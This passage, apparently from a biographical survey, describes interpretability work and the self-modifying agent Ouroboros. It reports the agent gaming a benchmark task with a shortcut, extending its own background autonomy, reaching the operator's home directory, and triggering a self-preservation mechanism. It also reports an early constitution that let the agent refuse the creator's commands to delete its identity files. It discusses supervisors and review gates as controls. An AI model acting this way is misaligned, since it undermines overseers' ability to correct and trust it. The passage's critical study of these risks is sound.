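In the next project, *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) scored linearity for individual tokens and released a set of open-source tools for inspecting language models, with an online demonstration. One tool, the logit lens, is an existing method that turns the embeddings of intermediate layers into word predictions. When Llama 3 8B was given German number words, the predictions from its intermediate layers were mostly English words, and the German ones appeared only in later layers.

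The main new tool estimates how much of the preceding text a single token's embeddings contain. It works in three steps:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the tool collects one token's embeddings from all layers.
2. A small network merges them into one vector.
3. A trained copy of the model tries to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector alone. The smaller its error, the more context the token holds.

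Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave the worst. The team concluded that models may use these seemingly minor tokens to store a summary of the text so far. To test whether the tokens matter in practice, they deleted punctuation and stopwords (common function words such as "the" and "and") from the questions of two tests, MMLU and BABILong. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong hides a few relevant facts in a long text.

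| Removed from the text | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, BABILong | Mistral 7B, MMLU | Mistral 7B, BABILong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 38.8% | 42.3% | 37.3% |
| Articles | 41.5% | 38.9% | 41.3% | 36.8% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% | 41.1% | 32.2% |
| Stopwords | 36.5% | 33.1% | 35.9% | 32.4% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 35.1% | 30.7% | 35.0% | 31.4% |
| Only what GPT-4o considered safe to remove | 40.3% | 36.0% | 39.2% | 31.2% |

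Across four models, accuracy fell in every comparison except one, Llama 3 8B on BABILong without articles. It is less clear that lost memory caused the drop. Text without commas or function words is unlike the text models are trained on, and some deletions change the meaning. The GPT-4o condition was meant to rule out changes of meaning, but on BABILong it lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy slightly more than deleting all stopwords and punctuation did. Deleting an equal number of other words would have been a helpful comparison, but the experiment did not include it.

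Razzhigaev and colleagues also report that tokens holding more context tend to change more linearly from layer to layer, and they call the correlation "strong". The coefficients range from 0.05 for Llama 3 8B to 0.56 for Gemma 2 9B, so even the highest accounts for less than a third of the variation.

Other research gives some support to the idea that punctuation stores information. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), from a project supported by AI Safety Camp, cites *LLM-Microscope* alongside a 2024 paper by Chauhan and Geiger. According to that paper's title, a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small "summarizes information on punctuation tokens".

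### Features for reasoning

In 2025 Razzhigaev also worked with sparse autoencoders. These small networks learn to express a model's activations (its internal numerical values) as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Many of these features respond to something people can recognise, such as computer code or a particular topic.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to look for features behind reasoning. Razzhigaev was fourth of seven authors and Oseledets was last. They studied an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The autoencoder rewrote the 4,096 activations at layer 19 in terms of 65,536 features, of which about 85 were active at a time, and captured 84% of the variation in the activations.

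To find candidates, the team compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with ordinary solutions to the same problems. They picked ten words typical of the former, of the kind of "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". Each feature $i$ then received a score:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = p_i H_i^{0.7} - q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three after, and $q_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ is between 0 and 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words, so a feature that detects only "however" scores low. The team inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

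Next they steered the model by amplifying one feature while the model wrote. The paper's title echoes a remark the steered model made after checking its solution to a geometry problem. In a first trial on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little or no effect and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. The team tested the best nine further, along with feature 3942, which shortened the model's reasoning. The table shows four of these ten features, with the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

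| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The abstract reports a 2.2% gain on a reasoning test and 20.5% longer reasoning, but these figures come from two different features, 4395 and 16778. The largest gain, on AIME 2024, came from feature 61104, which made the reasoning slightly shorter. The test has only 30 problems, so that gain amounts to four more correct answers. The MATH-500 gains are probably somewhat inflated, since the team used the same test to choose the features.

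The team also tested where the features come from. None of the 46 appeared in an autoencoder trained on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and only 4% appeared after further training on reasoning texts. When the team also switched to the reasoning model, 51% to 60% appeared, depending on the order of the steps. This is good evidence that the features are related to the model's reasoning training, though they could still represent a writing style the model picked up there.

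In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this second possibility. They took sparse autoencoders for several models, including the one by Galichin and colleagues, and collected features that are more active on reasoning texts than on other texts. Then they inserted a few of the words that activate each feature most strongly into texts that contain no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the model, layer and data. In the autoencoder by Galichin and colleagues, 77 of 100 features responded with one set of reasoning texts and 59 of 100 with another.

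Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the remaining features with the help of Gemini 3 Pro. The model wrote texts that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and rephrased reasoning texts so that the feature stopped responding. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. A possible reason, based on a mathematical argument in the paper, is that an autoencoder limited to a few features at a time can easily represent a recurring word like "wait", but not the many forms that reasoning takes.

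Ma and colleagues did not select their features by ReasonScore, so this is not a direct test of the 46 features. But ReasonScore starts from a list of words, so it is particularly open to the same objection. The steering gains don't rule out that objection. As Ma and colleagues point out, amplifying a feature that only stands for "wait" can make the model write the word more often, and the model may then go back and check its work. They also allow that reasoning could be spread over many features, which neither study would detect.

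Galichin and colleagues had already softened their claim. In the abstract of the first version, *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), they claimed "the first mechanistic account of reasoning in LLMs". In the 2026 conference version, they changed this to "the first step towards a mechanistic understanding".

### Machine-written text and SONAR-LLM

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) used the same technique to look for features in the small model Gemma 2 2B that distinguish machine-written from human text. The first author is Kristian Kuznetsov, not Razzhigaev's co-supervisor of the same surname, and the co-authors include Burnaev and Razzhigaev. They used steering to help work out what the features mean, with GPT-4o describing how the output changes as a feature gets stronger or weaker. Galichin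 and colleagues adopted this automatic method.

The work returned to building models with *SONAR-LLM* (2025), whose code the FusionBrain group hosts. SONAR-LLM predicts an embedding of 1,024 numbers for the whole next sentence instead of predicting the next token. An existing multilingual encoder, SONAR, supplies the embeddings of the earlier sentences, and its matching decoder turns the prediction into words. Training compares these words with the actual next sentence, token by token, and adjusts only the new model between the encoder and the decoder.

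## Ouroboros, an agent that rewrites its own code, and public statements on AI, 2026

In February 2026 Razzhigaev shifted his work from the internals of language models to the software around them. A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer as an agent, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Most developers finalize the harness before release, but Razzhigaev built Ouroboros, an agent that edits its own harness while in use.

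### The first version

Ouroboros dates from 16 February 2026. The first version ran in Google Colab, a service for running code in a web browser, and its owner gave it orders through a Telegram bot. It called commercial models over the internet and kept its code in Git, which stores each change as a commit and can restore earlier versions. The command /evolve set the agent to improving itself, one commit per cycle, and the instructions included a warning that this "burns money".

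According to the README (introductory page) for version 6.2.0 on GitHub, which credits Razzhigaev as creator, the agent completed more than 30 cycles in its first 24 hours "with zero human intervention" and went from version 4.1 to 4.25. Some changes were repairs, such as switching to a backup model when the main one kept returning empty replies (version 4.23) and pausing self-improvement after three empty replies in a row (version 4.24). But version 4.24.1 made the background loop, in which the agent works between tasks, start automatically at every launch. If the agent made this change unprompted, as the README implies, then within a day it had extended the time it spent working without orders.

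Razzhigaev still stepped in at times. The change log for version 5.0.2 records a ban on DeepSeek models "per creator directive". The project later moved to a desktop application for macOS, Linux and Windows.

### The paper and its authors

The August 2026 paper on Ouroboros has six authors and lists three affiliations for Razzhigaev: Lomonosov Moscow State University, Skoltech, and "FusionBrain Lab at AXXX Institute". Kuznetsov, who co-supervised the thesis, shares the last two. FusionBrain was an AIRI group in earlier years, and Razzhigaev's Hugging Face profile, which hosts the project's benchmark records, lists AIRI as his organisation. The paper does not explain how the AXXX Institute relates to AIRI or give job titles.

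Another co-author, Roman Yampolskiy, lists only one affiliation, Joi Lab, whose GitHub account hosts the original Ouroboros code. He is almost certainly the University of Louisville computer scientist of the same name, because Built In's *Dr. Roman V. Yampolskiy* describes that researcher as AI safety advisor at Joi AI, a company that offers AI companions. Joi Lab presumably belongs to Joi AI, though the paper does not mention the company.

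### How a change gets into the code

Razzhigaev and colleagues describe two ways a change can begin. In free evolution, the agent's task is to improve itself. It examines its own system, picks something to improve and makes the change, and finishing one cycle can schedule the next. In experience-driven evolution, ordinary work or a conversation exposes a fault, and the agent decides whether to repair it. In both cases, the new code must pass the same review before it goes live.

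People in the public channels of Hope, the Ouroboros deployment that the team studied most closely, complained that it sometimes sent the same message twice. Such complaints go into a list of possible improvements, along with faults the agent finds itself. Users cannot order a change, so the agent first had to decide that the problem was real and worth fixing. It then traced the repeats to a fault in the code that sends messages and wrote a guard against sending an identical message again.

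The guard then had to pass the commit gate. Automatic checks come first, covering things like version numbers and file sizes. The system also computes a fingerprint of the proposed edit, a short code that changes if the edit does. Several language models then review the edit against the agent's constitution, a document of written principles, and can block it. The system computes the fingerprint again after the review, and the commit fails if the edit has changed. The guard passed and became part of the running code, and the agent recorded the fault as a class of error to watch for. Since the guard looks for exact copies, it would presumably miss a repeat in different words.

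The agent found another fault without outside help. Its reviews of its own code kept failing because the review material no longer fitted into the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, although the model had appeared to be unavailable. The repair ranks files by how closely they connect to the rest of the program and includes the most connected ones, up to a size limit. In February, one of the agent's principles was that all its code should fit into a single context window, but by August Hope's code had reached 175,755 lines. The reviews may now be more likely to miss a fault in a file that few others depend on.

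The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier agent from 2025, also rewrites its own code. It selects changes by how well the altered agent scores on benchmarks, whereas Ouroboros relies on reviewers who read the edit. Review suits an agent that talks to people all day, since no benchmark covers most of their complaints. But reviewers can only judge whether a change looks sound, without measuring whether it makes the agent better.

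### Hope

Hope has run since late February 2026 as a single agent with one memory. People reach it by web chat, voice, Telegram, Discord, X, website comments and email. The team published these figures for the 161 days to 6 August:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| People who took part | about 3,600 |
| Public messages handled | 222,474 |
| Voice calls | 3,166 |
| Emails | 5,507 |
| Model costs | $110,600 |
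| Commits that changed the agent's own code | 1,085 |
| Edits submitted for review | 1,522 |
| Share of recent edits blocked in review | 63.5% |

Ouroboros changed its own code nearly seven times a day and wrote 94.2% of the commits. Its models cost almost $700 a day.

A gate that blocks 63.5% of edits is more than a formality, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the totals. If every commit had passed through review, 1,085 commits from 1,522 attempts would mean only 29% of attempts failed over the whole period. Perhaps the reviewers became stricter, the edits got worse, or many commits skipped review, as restorations of earlier versions may do. The paper does not define "recent". It also does not estimate how many harmful edits got through, which would be a better measure of the review's quality than the number blocked.

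Under the constitution, the agent is supposed to repair whole classes of error instead of single cases. Hope's register lists 40 classes with 659 recurrences, an average of about 16 per class. Many faults evidently kept recurring, though the count does not separate recurrences before a repair from those after it.

Hope is also a single case, as Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge. The deployment shows that an agent can keep rewriting its code for months and stay in service, but measuring how much the rewriting improved the agent would require a comparison, such as a copy that could not edit itself.

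### Benchmark results

The team measured performance separately, on frozen copies of the harness. The table shows the strongest rival that the paper names for each test.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ouroboros | Strongest named rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Difficult tasks in a command-line terminal | 86.74%, with Opus 5 | 83.8%, Claude Code with Fable 5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer with its usual programs | 90.69%, with Opus 5 | 90.19%, Intelligence-Indeed |
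| CL-Bench | Learning over a series of tasks | 0.2301, with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.1960, Sonnet 4.6 with past interactions in the prompt |
| SWE-bench Pro | Long programming tasks across many files | 58.2%, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.4%, Codex with the same model |
| GAIA | Questions that require web search and other tools | 78.2%, with Sonnet 5 | 78.8%, Claude Code with the same model |

The first three scores were records when the paper came out in August 2026. On Terminal-Bench, the agent tried each of 89 tasks five times and succeeded in 387 of 445 attempts. When the team reviewed the attempts, it found that one success was a shortcut. The agent was supposed to build a system that publishes files from Git to a website, but it had put content on the site in advance without completing the system. The team asked the benchmark's maintainers to count that attempt as a failure, which lowered the score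 from 86.97% to 86.74%.

Razzhigaev and colleagues give the standard error of a score in this range as about 1.7 points, and describe their lead over Claude Code as roughly two standard errors. But Claude Code's score has an error of about the same size, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points. The lead of 2.9 points is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors and could well be chance. The two agents also ran different models, so even a solid lead would not show which harness was better. The OSWorld record rests on a single run and a lead of half a percentage point, which is less than two of the 361 tasks.

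The tests that used the same model on both sides are better evidence about the harness. On CL-Bench, Ouroboros scored 17% higher than plain Sonnet 4.6 with the history in its prompt, and 24% higher than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Ouroboros could keep notes between tasks in this test, so the result is decent evidence that its memory system works. But some stored lessons went out of date, the agent sometimes retrieved a lesson from the wrong subject, and it recorded some useful lessons only after the failure they would have prevented.

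The task names in SWE-bench Pro identify the published commit that contains the solution, and both Ouroboros and Codex found solutions through web search or the project's history. The team removed every task on which either had done so, which left 655. The remaining 1.2-point gap is well within chance ($p = 0.40$), and the 0.6-point gap on GAIA probably is too. Matching established products from OpenAI and Anthropic is still a good result for a small team.

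None of these tests measured the effect of self-modification, because the harness could not change during them. The frozen copies also belong to a separate line of development from Hope, so the scores do not apply to the code that Hope wrote over those months. Measuring the effect would require running an early and a late version of one lineage with the same model, and the paper reports no such comparison. *Ouroboros and the Self-Developing Agent* (2026), a commentary that compares the project with Codex, introduces the scores right after mentioning the agent's "hundreds of autonomous evolution cycles". A reader could easily conclude that the cycles produced the scores, which may be true but has not been tested.

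### Keeping control of a self-modifying agent

In a joint position on the risks of self-improving AI, the paper's six authors argue that the process that makes an agent more capable can also expand its autonomy or weaken the controls on its later actions. For example, an agent that picks its own models could switch to a more capable one or one that refuses fewer requests, and the cost could rise many times over while users saw the same interface. The team therefore treats a change of model as something to record and audit.

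Their general solution is to keep final authority in a part of the system the agent does not edit. A separate supervisor program starts and stops the agent. It handles the operator's stop command before the agent receives it and shuts down all the agent's processes. The spending limit is also outside the agent, which cannot raise it with its ordinary tools. In public channels, the agent cannot access the tools for committing code, restarting or running system commands, so strangers cannot persuade it to use them there.

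The early change log shows why an outside spending limit is useful. Before version 6.0, the agent's own budget count left out what the background loop spent, so an agent relying on that count could have overspent unintentionally. Version 6.2 fixed another error, which had counted other costs twice.

The strength of the controls depends partly on the owner's settings. In the strictest mode the agent cannot edit its own code, while in the loosest it can edit even the protected files that govern it, subject to review. Another setting skips the reviewer that checks the whole codebase rather than only the edit. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots because they are also language models. This is probably the most serious weakness, since adding more reviewers of the same kind would not remove it.

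The team also found gaps in isolation. In earlier GAIA runs, the agent could access the operator's home directory and leave files on the operator's desktop. The team corrected the file paths but acknowledges that complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox.

No recorded episode shows the agent resisting shutdown, but the paper describes no experiment designed to provoke resistance. In one incident, after a near-total deletion of the agent's uncommitted code, a self-preservation mechanism from earlier development started up before the operator reset the system. The authors conclude that such mechanisms may evolve with the agent, but that the supervisor must always be able to halt the agent, replace it or restore an earlier version.

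### From "digital being" to operational logs

The early README has a very different tone. It calls Ouroboros "a digital being", attributes an "inner life" to it and names the background loop "background consciousness". The GitHub page for the desktop version kept the phrase "digital being". The paper treats the agent's first-person writing solely as operational logs, but it keeps some of the earlier language, calling Hope a "living-agent experiment" and crediting it as a "system contributor", though not as an author.

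The agent's constitution also changed in substance. In the February version, the first principle, agency, took priority in any conflict with the others. Version 5.2 added that no command, even from the creator, could delete the files that define the agent's identity. This gave the agent written grounds for disobeying, though the owner kept practical control through an existing stop command and budget limit. In the version printed in the paper, agency no longer justifies getting around review. The operator's power to shut down, roll back or replace the agent comes first, and no argument from the constitution may delay an emergency stop. The agent still may not delete the five core principles.

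Joi AI has gone further than the README by promoting a digital character named Hope as the first "AI Sapiens", its term for a fully conscious digital being, according to Compare the Cloud's *AI Companion Platform Says Its Chatbot Has Developed Consciousness*. The company cites emotional responses, favourite users and displays of temper as evidence. The article objects that models trained on human conversation can produce this behaviour without any inner experience, and that a companion business has an obvious commercial reason to present its product as alive. The name and Yampolskiy's work for Joi AI suggest that this character is the Hope of the paper, but neither the article nor the paper makes the connection.
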